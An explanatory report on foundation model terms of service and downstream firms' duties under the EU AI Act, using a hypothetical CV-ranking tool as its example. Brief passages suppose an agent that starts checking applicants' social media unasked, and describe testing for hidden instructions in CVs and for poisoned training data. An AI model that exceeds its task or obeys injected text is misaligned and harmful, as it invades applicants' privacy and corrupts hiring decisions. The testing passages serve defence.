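# Whether foundation model terms of service let downstream firms meet their safety obligations

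## The parties, the contracts and three separate questions

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other firms can adapt to many tasks. Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral develop these models and sell access to them, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Other businesses, called downstream firms, build their own systems on these models. A bank might use one to sort complaints, or a software company might use one to rank job applicants. Downstream firms have legal duties for what they build. Depending on the system and the country, they may have to assess its risks, test it, monitor it in use and explain it to a regulator or to the people it affects. The model provider has much of the knowledge they need to do this, and most of them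 use the model under a standard contract that the provider wrote and they did not negotiate.

### From model provider to affected person

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has the fullest vocabulary for the chain. It distinguishes models from systems. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a model is a building block that becomes part of an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

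The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the roles. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (the AI Act's term for a foundation model), or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name. A "downstream provider" integrates a model into a system. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software house builds a CV-ranking product on someone else's model, it is the downstream provider, and the employer that uses the product is the deployer. The job applicant is the affected person and has no contract with the model provider. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement expressly excludes any rights for third parties.

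One firm can hold two of these roles at once. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its own loan officers is the tool's deployer and also its provider, because the Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service. A model provider that sells a chatbot built on its own model is also a downstream provider.

Roles can also change after the purchase. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk systems are those with uses that the Act subjects to its strictest product rules, such as recruitment or credit scoring. An employer that buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it to rank applicants may well meet the third condition just by writing a page of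 instructions, without any engineering. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that EU legislators have moved them to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028, and that guidelines on responsibilities along the chain are still in preparation.

Scholars use the same words for different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the firm that adapts a model the "deployer" and the firm that uses the adapted model the "user". The Act's terms for these firms are "downstream provider" and "deployer". *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developers" to mean firms that modify a model, for instance by training it further or building software around it. It does not cover firms that use a model as supplied.

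Both groups argue that no one in the chain has all the relevant information. Reed and colleagues argue that the model provider knows its model's limitations and failure modes but not how others will use it, while the downstream firm understands the use but may not know the failure modes. Williams and colleagues add that a firm that modifies a model may be unable to find or reduce the risks it has created if it lacks access to the underlying model or information about it, and that the model provider cannot foresee every modification. These arguments are based on how the chain is structured and do not establish how much information firms share under a particular contract.

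### What the contract consists of

The contract includes several documents besides the one with "agreement" or "terms" in its title. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, incorporate by reference a usage policy, a list of supported regions, a set of service-specific terms, a data processing addendum and the price page. OpenAI's contract has a similar structure. Its *Terms & policies* page lists nearly forty documents, most of them irrelevant to any one customer, and each customer has to work out which ones bind it.

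The layers do different jobs:

- The **main agreement** covers payment, confidentiality, suspension, termination, liability and disputes.
- **Service-specific terms** add rules for particular products and features.
- The **usage policy** lists forbidden uses and uses allowed only on conditions.
- The **data processing addendum** governs personal data that the model provider handles on the customer's behalf.
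- The **documentation** is the technical guidance on how the service works and how to use it.

A firm that reads only the main agreement can miss terms that matter to its product. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, includes a two-sentence section on medical use, which states that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The May 2025 main agreement does not mention this, though it would matter to a company building a symptom checker. If the documents conflict, the service-specific terms override the main agreement. Only the order form ranks above them, and the remaining policies rank last.

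OpenAI's documentation contractually binds both the company and its customers. The service terms require customers to use the API only in accordance with the documentation. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised in return that its services would conform to the documentation "in all material respects". The service a firm is entitled to therefore depends partly on the wording of technical web pages.

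A firm can accept either company's terms just by using the services. Anthropic's terms take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first accesses the services, whichever is earlier. OpenAI's data processing addendum, in force since 1 January 2026, treats clicking "I agree", accepting an order form and using the services as equivalent (OpenAI, 2025). A developer trying out the API may therefore start a contract that the firm's lawyers have never seen. Both companies require whoever accepts to have legal authority to bind the firm, so if an employee lacks that authority, it is unclear whether the firm is bound.

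The terms can also change after a customer accepts them. Anthropic may update its terms on 30 days' notice, which it can give by posting the new terms, and changes that respond to new law take effect immediately. Any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes it judges material and treats continued use as acceptance. Updates do not apply to order forms signed before OpenAI gave notice, unless they are needed to comply with the law or concern newly launched features. Customers who ordered through an automated web page do not get that protection.

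### Four terms of contract law

A *contract of adhesion* is a standard-form contract that one party drafts and offers to the other to take or leave. The label describes how the contract came about and does not settle whether its terms are fair or whether a court will enforce them. Most business contracts for foundation models fit the description, as some of their clauses show. OpenAI declares void any terms that a customer prints on its own purchase order, and Anthropic has both sides agree that neither counts as the drafter.

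A *warranty* is a promise that something is true of the goods or service, for instance that it works as described. If the promise turns out to be false, the buyer has a claim. A *warranty disclaimer* withholds such promises, typically with the words "as is".

A *liability cap* sets the most that one party can recover from the other, whatever it has lost. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the fees of the previous twelve months as the general limit, with exceptions. Under that limit, a firm that pays €3,000 a month and loses €1 million through the model provider's breach could recover at most €36,000.

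An *indemnity* is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Either party to a contract can give one. Anthropic agrees to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property, and customers agree to defend Anthropic against claims arising from, among other things, their breaches of the usage policy.

### Three kinds of agreement

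Model providers offer different contracts to different customers, and a finding about one kind of contract can be wrong for another. Consumer terms cover individuals who use a chatbot. Business terms cover firms that use the API or buy workplace subscriptions. Negotiated agreements cover large customers that have obtained changes to the standard text.

A plan called "Enterprise" does not necessarily come with a negotiated contract. Anthropic applies its standard commercial terms to both its Enterprise plan and its API. OpenAI also applies its standard Services Agreement, in force since 1 January 2026, to ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the agreement's scope line as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in company terms.

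Much of the published research concerns consumers. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, put 59 questions to the terms of six services: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. They worked from copies archived on 6 November 2025, had two people annotate each service independently, and expressly left out enterprise services. Some of their results carry over to downstream firms and some do not:

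| Subject | Consumer terms of six services | Business terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Pandit and colleagues report use for training by default | Anthropic may not train on customer content; OpenAI (May 2025) does so only with explicit consent |
| Warranties | All six disclaim them | Anthropic disclaims nearly all; OpenAI (May 2025) promises conformity with its documentation |
| Changes to the service | All six allow them without notice | OpenAI (May 2025) notifies customers of updates that materially reduce functionality |

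On training data, then, anyone who cites the study against a business contract has it backwards. On warranties they are close to right.

A study's age causes the same problem. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski, Cifrodelli and two co-authors, 2025) covered model providers and some downstream deployers, which makes it unusually relevant. But it was a pilot study of terms from January to March 2023. According to Pandit and colleagues, it found that the terms put the risk of copyright infringement unconditionally on the user. Anthropic and OpenAI now indemnify their business customers against many such claims.

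*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) is a more recent analysis by two legal scholars, but Equitable Growth, the research organisation that published it, presents the results as a risk to American consumers in its summary, *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* does cover business contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that rates how far technology contracts favour each side. However, it covers AI vendors in general, so it is weak evidence about the few companies that train foundation models.

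Negotiated agreements are the hardest to study because the parties seldom publish them. Sales to the US government give a partial view. Carahsoft, a reseller that supplies federal agencies, has posted a separate enterprise agreement that OpenAI offers to government buyers, with a signature page. In a reseller version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI removes acceptance by click or use, so the customer is bound only by accepting the order form. The government edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise takes effect on the date in the first order rather than on first access. These edits show that providers sometimes change their standard terms, though the reason may be procurement rules more than hard bargaining.

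### Permission, information and loss

Complaints that these contracts are "one-sided" tend to run together three questions, each with its own answer:

1. Does the contract permit the use?
2. Does the firm get the information and access it needs to comply with its legal duties?
3. Who pays when something goes wrong?

The answer to the first question is mostly in the usage policy and the service-specific terms, and the answer to the third is in the warranties, liability caps and indemnities. None of the contract documents obviously covers the second question, except for personal data. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI promises reasonable assistance with the customer's duties under data protection law, including help with impact assessments.

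Suppose that the software house with the CV-ranking product pays its model provider €50,000 a year, and that the usage policy allows recruitment tools. The provider tells the software house about known weaknesses, gives it access for testing and warns it before changing the model, but disclaims every warranty and caps its own liability at a year's fees. Rejected applicants sue over discrimination and win €2 million. The software house bears at least €1.95 million of that, and perhaps all of it. Yet it had what it needed to test, document and monitor the product, so it could still comply with its safety obligations.

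If the terms were reversed, the model provider would pay every claim brought over the product, without limit, but would not disclose known weaknesses, allow proper testing or say when the model changes. The software house would be protected from the cost of lawsuits, but it could not show a regulator how the product behaves or notice that an update had made the rankings worse for older applicants. It would be in breach of its duties before anyone was harmed, and the provider's payments would not give it the test results it lacks.

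For that reason, a higher liability cap, often the first thing a customer's lawyer asks for, may not help the customer comply. It might give the model provider a stronger motive to share what it knows, but it would not give the customer a right to that information.

The answer to the first question can still change the other two. A firm that breaks Anthropic's usage policy risks suspension and has to defend Anthropic against any resulting claims. Under the AI Act, permission can also affect what information a firm receives. When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. Under the European Commission's text of Article 25, as amended in 2026, that duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk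 one.

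## What a downstream firm has to know to meet its safety duties

How much a firm needs to learn from its model provider depends on what its duties require it to know. A company with 40 employees might sell employers a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads a job description and a few hundred CVs. The tool sends each CV to a foundation model through an API, along with the job description and two pages of the company's instructions. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation, and the recruiter sees a ranked list. The company did no training of its own, cannot inspect the model, and accepted the provider's standard terms online.

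Under the EU AI Act, the company is a downstream provider, its customers are deployers, and its tool is a high-risk system, even if the tool only ranks applicants to help a recruiter decide. The Act exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people. Scoring applicants is profiling because it evaluates their personal characteristics, such as their performance at work, by automated means.

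*AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also treat CV scoring as high-risk, even if a human makes the final hiring decision. The company could not avoid that classification by forbidding high-risk uses in its contract if its marketing showed that it meant the tool for hiring.

### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national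 authorities.

If the company's tool is already on the market on 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the company may keep selling the unchanged version to new customers. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Act does not define a significant design change, but replacing the underlying model could well be one. Model providers retire old models, so the company might be forced to make that change and lose its exemption.

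### The duties and the facts they require

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows the requirements as they now stand. Articles 9 to 15 concern the company's product, while Articles 26 and 27 concern the employer's use of it. Each duty requires some facts that a firm can find out for itself and others that only the model provider has, unless it shares them:

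| Duty | What the firm can find out itself | What only the model provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | How often the tool misranks test CVs; how recruiters might misuse it | Failures that its own testers have seen; incidents at other customers |
| Data (Art. 10) | Origin, coverage and quality of the test CVs and any data the firm adds | What the training data contain and whom they underrepresent |
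| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | The tool's design, instructions and test results | How it trained and evaluated the model |
| Logging (Art. 12) | CVs, scores, times and recruiters' decisions | Unannounced changes to the model or its filters |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Accuracy on test CVs, overall and by group | Known conditions that make the model less accurate; its retirement date |
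| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Whether recruiters notice errors and can overrule the tool | Any internal evidence of why the model gives a score |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Stability of scores; resistance to tricks in CVs | Attacks elsewhere; tampering with training data; planned changes |
| Employer's use and monitoring (Art. 26) | Odd rankings, complaints and overrides in its own hiring | Whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere |
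| Fundamental rights assessment (Art. 27) | Who is affected, how often and how they can complain | Evaluation results that show which groups the model treats worse |

Articles 25 and 53 require others in the chain to pass on some of the information in the last column, and some US states have their own disclosure rules. Each row summarizes a lot of detail. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation annex into a 488-question checklist for a tool like this one.

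### What the company's own tests can show

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the product's life. The company has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It then has to reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the product, the company must set measures and thresholds and then test the product against them.

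The duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A weakness in the model can be one of these risks, even though the company cannot retrain the model. For example, if the company knew that the model handled CVs in some language badly, it could send those CVs straight to a human.

The company can do much of the testing alone. It can ask three recruiters to score 500 CVs and compare their scores with the tool's. It can submit the same CV 20 times to see how much the score varies. It can change a name, a birth year or a gap in employment and see whether the score changes. It can add white text to a CV's white background, with an instruction to rank the candidate first, and check whether the score rises.

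Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If a failure affects a share *p* of CVs, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one CV in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 tests, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This assumes that the test CVs resemble the real ones. Suppose the failure affects a tenth of CVs written in Maltese and no others. Testing 3,000 English CVs would never reveal it, but testing 30 Maltese ones would have about a 96% chance of doing so. A model provider that has already seen the failure can therefore save the company a lot of testing by telling it which CVs to test.

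Article 15 requires the tool to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but gives no number. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that firms state their thresholds openly and justify them. They derive the robustness threshold from the firm's documented baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art. The company can measure its own baseline, but the model provider's evaluation results would make the minimum easier to set.

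The company also has to keep the tool consistent over time. When the model changes, earlier test results may no longer hold, and the company cannot plan new tests unless it knows when the change will happen. However, notice from the model provider would not cover every change. Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical credit-advice chatbot whose rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9% after the firm rebuilds the collection of documents that the chatbot searches, even though the model stays the same. An edit to the ranking company's two pages of instructions could have a similar effect, and nobody outside the company would know about it.

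Article 15 also covers deliberate attacks. The company can test for instructions hidden in CVs, but it cannot check whether someone planted misleading material in the model's training data.

### Training data and technical documentation

Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company has to examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination. It is unclear how far this applies to a firm that uses someone else's model. The article's last paragraph applies the requirements only to test data if developing the system does not involve training a model. The company trained nothing, so it can argue that it is responsible only for its test CVs. But the article's opening paragraph covers systems that "make use of" techniques for training AI models, and the tool depends on a trained model. A regulator who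 read it that way would expect the company to know things about the training data that it cannot find out.

Paul and Nandy take a middle position, arguing that a downstream firm must document the layers it controls, such as data for further training and documents the system searches, but may rely on the model provider's published summary for the original training data. This seems the more workable reading, since it does not require a small company to document data it has never seen. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the point.

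Even on that reading, facts about the training data would help the company manage risk. If it learned that the data contained few CVs from older workers, it would have a good reason to test for age bias first.

Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation before it sells the tool, and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to show a regulator how the tool meets the other requirements. An annex lists the contents, which include any pre-trained components from other firms and how the company has integrated them. The company is small, so it may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce. This should reduce the paperwork, but the company still has to obtain the facts that go into the form.

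### Logs, instructions and human oversight

Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically, so that the company can spot risks and monitor how the product performs. The company can log each CV, its score, the time, the recruiter's decision and the model version that the API reports. If the model provider adjusts a filter without changing the version number, the company will be able to see from its logs that the scores have shifted, but not why.

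Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the tool is, which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The company can measure most of this with its own test CVs. But the instructions must also give the tool's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates, and the company cannot work those out without knowing how long the model provider will keep the model available.

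Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the tool properly. Recruiters need to understand its limits, notice unexpected results, interpret scores, avoid trusting it too readily and be able to overrule or stop it. The company can build the controls, then plant errors in trial rankings to see whether recruiters notice them.

Helping recruiters interpret a score is harder. The explanation next to each score comes from the same model, and it may sound plausible without reflecting how the model produced the score. The company can get better evidence of what affects the score by changing one detail of a CV at a time, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

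All of this becomes harder as the tool does more by itself. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. If the ranking tool also wrote to applicants and arranged interviews, the company would have many more possible failures to anticipate and recruiters many more steps to check.

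### What the employer has to know

The employer depends heavily on the company's instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow them when using and monitoring the tool, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

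Gaps in information therefore carry over from one firm to the next. If the model provider does not tell the company about a weakness and the company's own tests miss it, its instructions will not mention it. An employer that follows those instructions will have no reason to watch for the problem.

The employer must also report problems back to the company. If it has reason to think that the tool could present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the company and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking can count even if nobody is physically harmed. But Article 26 does not require anyone to warn other firms that use the same model, so two ranking companies that build on it could each discover the same fault only after it had harmed their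 own customers' applicants.

Article 27 applies to fewer organisations. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The Commission's *Recital 96* page links public services to areas such as education, healthcare and housing. A city council would therefore have to do this assessment before using the ranking tool, and a private hospital probably would too, but a supermarket would not.

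The council would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, whom it will affect, what specific harms could follow, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The council knows its own hiring process, but to assess the possible harms it has to take into account the information in the company's instructions, so it depends indirectly on what the model provider told the company.

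### Duties that already apply

Parts of the AI Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans on certain practices and the duty to support staff's AI literacy have applied since February 2025, and the transparency rules since August 2026. The company can comply with most of these without knowing much about how the model works. The duties that currently require it to know more come from older law.

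The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. This includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them. Ranking applicants can easily fall into this category. The employer normally carries out the assessment, with the company's help. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards.

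For this assessment, the employer needs to know where the model provider stores the CVs, for how long, and who else can see them. The data processing addendum is the natural place to look for this. The employer also needs to know how accurate and fair the scores are, which goes beyond data handling. From December 2027, Article 26 will require employers to draw on the instructions for use when they make this assessment. Until then, they have to ask the company for the same information.

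The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made solely by automated means. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking could count if the recruiter looks only at the top ten names. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The company can do that by varying the details of a CV, without help from the model provider.

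Discrimination law focuses on outcomes, so some of the facts a firm needs are easier to obtain. EU law forbids hiring practices that appear neutral but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them as an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. US federal law has a similar rule. If 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%) reach the shortlist, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a traditional US rule of thumb, anything below 80% is a warning sign. The employer can calculate this ratio from its own records, though it does not prove discrimination by itself.

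Justifying the difference takes more work, because the employer would need evidence that the scores predict job performance. It could gather this by comparing past scores with later results. The employer cannot defend itself simply by saying that it does not know how the model works. In the Danfoss case of 1989, the Court of Justice held that once women showed that they earned less on average, an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. The company may also face claims. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a supplier of screening software, as an agent of the employers that use its software.

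Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under several conditions. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. The company can keep its ethnicity labels on its own servers and send the model only the CVs. A CV that mentions a disability is harder to handle, because the test sends that information to the model provider.

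The law of negligence requires firms to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to others. Negligence law matters less for the ranking tool than for a symptom checker, because common-law courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses such as a missed job. Under a well-known test set out by the US judge Learned Hand in 1947, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*. If €20,000 of testing would remove a 2% chance of a €2 million injury, the firm should do the testing because it would prevent an expected loss of €40,000.

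The firm's estimate of *P* depends partly on what the model provider tells it. If the provider has seen its model confuse two drugs but has told nobody, the maker of the symptom checker may reasonably think the risk is close to zero. Courts ask what a careful firm in its position would have known, so a fault it could not have discovered may not count against it, but failing to read a warning in the model's documentation probably would. Once the provider has warned the firm, the firm has to act on the warning, and tests that once seemed too expensive may become part of reasonable care.

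## What usage policies require of the customer, and what the contracts let it learn

The company that sells the CV-ranking tool also owes duties to its model provider, most of them set out in the provider's usage policy. Several overlap with the safety duties described above, and they bind the company now, a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. In return, the company needs information about the model from the provider, but the contracts entitle it to very little.

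### From bans to conditions

Early usage policies consisted mainly of bans. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 model developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and that of Writer, a smaller start-up, 14. Twenty-six developers expressly banned disinformation, but only eight mentioned medical advice and only seven mentioned surveillance. Klyman counted a restriction only where a policy used nearly identical wording. The totals therefore measure detail better than strictness, because one broad ban on harmful use can rule out as much as twenty narrow ones.

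The survey also found that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI required customers to get their applications approved in advance until October 2022 and to register them until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for breaches. Customers now have to judge for themselves whether the policy allows their products, though they can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced it wrongly.

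OpenAI and Anthropic revised their usage policies in November 2026, and both now set conditions on high-risk uses. OpenAI forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, credit, insurance, housing, education and medicine.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific, listing eleven high-risk areas, including employment, which covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". A qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. That person needs the training or experience to evaluate it and the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the decision. Applicants must be able to see clearly that AI helped produce the recommendation, but the customer doesn't have to name the model.

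It is less clear how much the recruiter has to review. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the ten highest-ranked CVs, the employer rejects 290 people based on scores that nobody checked. The employer could argue that the ranked list is a single recommendation, which the recruiter reviewed. But the review has to be meaningful, and a recruiter probably couldn't judge the ranking without opening most of the CVs. Reading all 300 at three minutes each would take 15 hours and remove much of the reason for buying the tool. Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but hiring is not one of them.

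Anthropic presented most of the November changes as clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). One of them matters a lot to companies that sell software to businesses. In 2025, the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing uses but not business-to-business ones (Anthropic, *Usage policy update*). The ranking company sells to employers, so it could have argued that it was exempt. The new requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

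Other providers have used similar conditions. Microsoft's 2023 code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI Service required customers to build in meaningful human oversight and test their applications thoroughly. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, required human supervision for automated decisions that could seriously affect people's rights in areas such as employment and healthcare. Meta included its policy in the licence for its downloadable model Llama 2 and required developers to tell end users about their systems' known dangers. Klyman recorded that in 2024 Mistral kept its restrictions in its general terms of use.

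### Uses that might be forbidden altogether

Human review may not be enough to make the ranking tool acceptable to OpenAI. OpenAI's policy separately forbids evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, such as by profiling, and makes no exception for tools with human review. Scoring applicants is profiling under EU law. OpenAI probably does not mean to forbid every hiring tool, since it lists employment among the areas where human review is required. But its policy does not define profiling, so the company would be wise to get a written answer from OpenAI before it builds a product on that reading.

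A fault in the model could also put the company in breach. Anthropic forbids users to "engage in or promote discriminatory practices" based on protected attributes such as gender or disability. Suppose the model marks down CVs that mention a disability, and neither the company nor the employer notices. If the ban is read literally, the company could break the policy because of a weakness that Anthropic knew about and the company did not. The ban appears under a heading about inciting violence and hateful behaviour, which suggests that it concerns deliberate conduct, but Anthropic's commercial terms rule out using headings to interpret the contract.

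Both providers also restrict professional advice. OpenAI's policy now forbids building or offering tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The previous wording, which Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes, concerned the "provision" of such advice, while the new wording refers directly to firms that build the tools. One commentator in the article argued that OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

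Firms often already have the responsibilities that usage policies place on them. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, points out that the providers' restrictions match a trend in US state law. California and other states have passed laws requiring licensed professionals to oversee generative AI in healthcare. Where such a law applies, a firm that fails to provide this oversight could face the regulator and also lose access to the model under the usage policy.

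OpenAI's service terms go further for medical products, describing the services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment" of health problems. This wording does not expressly ban a symptom checker, but customers are responsible for complying with the law in any medical use. Under EU law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer intends, so the statement helps OpenAI argue that its model is not one. The company that markets a symptom checker takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to justify relying on a component whose supplier disclaims that use.

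### Responsibility for agents

The same service terms include a section on agents, covering OpenAI's "dots" and related features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for what it does. The customer must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications.

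Anthropic makes users responsible for their agents' compliance with its policy, including when the agents act through browsers, tools or connected systems. A help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples of prohibited uses, such as monitoring people's online activities without notification or consent. Anthropic plans to add examples as agents become more capable. If the ranking tool could browse the web and started checking applicants' social media accounts, the company might be in breach even though nobody had told the tool to do so.

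The appropriate amount of oversight depends on how often an agent fails and how. A firm that has seen 50 successful runs may reasonably check one action in ten. It would choose differently if it knew that the provider's own testers had seen the agent send confidential files to the wrong person. Neither company promises customers that kind of information in its terms.

### How the rules reach the employer

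The employer that buys the ranking tool has no contract with the model provider, so the provider can bind it only through the ranking company. A flow-down clause does this by requiring a customer to impose the provider's rules on its own customers and users. For example, under OpenAI's service terms, customers that use Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices, must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their end users to do the same.

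For most other rules, the providers get a similar result by holding the customer responsible for its users. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer must not "permit" end users to break the usage policies or the other restrictions. End users include everyone who uses the customer's application. If one of them breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer does not act promptly.

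Anthropic's usage policy applies directly to the end users of products built on its model, Claude. An employer may never have heard of the policy, but Anthropic can suspend the ranking company's access if it reasonably believes that any of the company's users are breaking the policy. One careless employer could therefore interrupt the service for all the others.

To protect itself, the company needs matching rules in its own contracts. It could require each employer to appoint a qualified reviewer, tell applicants about the AI, and accept suspension if it does neither. The company also needs a way to check whether employers comply. The logs it must keep under the AI Act could show whether recruiters opened the lower-ranked CVs, but not whether they read them carefully.

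Section D.3 of Anthropic's commercial terms also requires customers to warn users not to rely on factual statements in the model's outputs without checking them independently. Customers must also "evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case", including whether a human should review them. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. Leaving this evaluation to the customer is a reasonable starting point, because the ranking company knows far more about hiring than its provider does. But the evaluation is much easier to do well with the provider's test results, and neither contract gives the company a right to them.

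### Who has to tell whom

The contracts require the customer to disclose more about its use than the provider has to disclose about its model:

| Subject | Anthropic's commercial terms (November 2026) | OpenAI's agreement (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and use | Customer must cooperate with reasonable requests | Customer must keep its account details accurate |
| Compromised accounts | Customer must report them promptly | Customer must report unauthorised access promptly |
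| Known defects, incidents and evaluation results | No promise to customers | No promise to customers |
| Security audits | No promise in the main terms | Latest reports on request, at most once a year |
| Changes to the service | No promise of notice in the main terms | Notice of updates that materially reduce functionality |
| Suspension | Reasonable efforts to give notice | Reasonable efforts to give advance notice, with exceptions |

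Section D.2 of Anthropic's terms, the clearest example, requires the company to cooperate with any reasonable request that supports compliance with the usage policy. Anthropic can therefore ask what the ranking tool does or who uses it. This makes sense for a provider trying to prevent misuse, but no clause lets the company ask whether Anthropic's testers have seen the model underrate older applicants.

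Anthropic's usage policy also asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. Suppose a CV-ranking company reports that the model handles CVs in Maltese badly. Anthropic might fix the problem or publish a warning, but the contract would not require it to do either, or to warn a second CV-ranking company that sells to employers in Malta.

OpenAI's usage policies contain the sentence "We publish what our systems can and can't do". It appears in an introduction to the company's general approach and does not specify what OpenAI will publish or when, so a customer would struggle to enforce it. The information may well appear in a public system card, but the customer cannot rely on the contract to get it.

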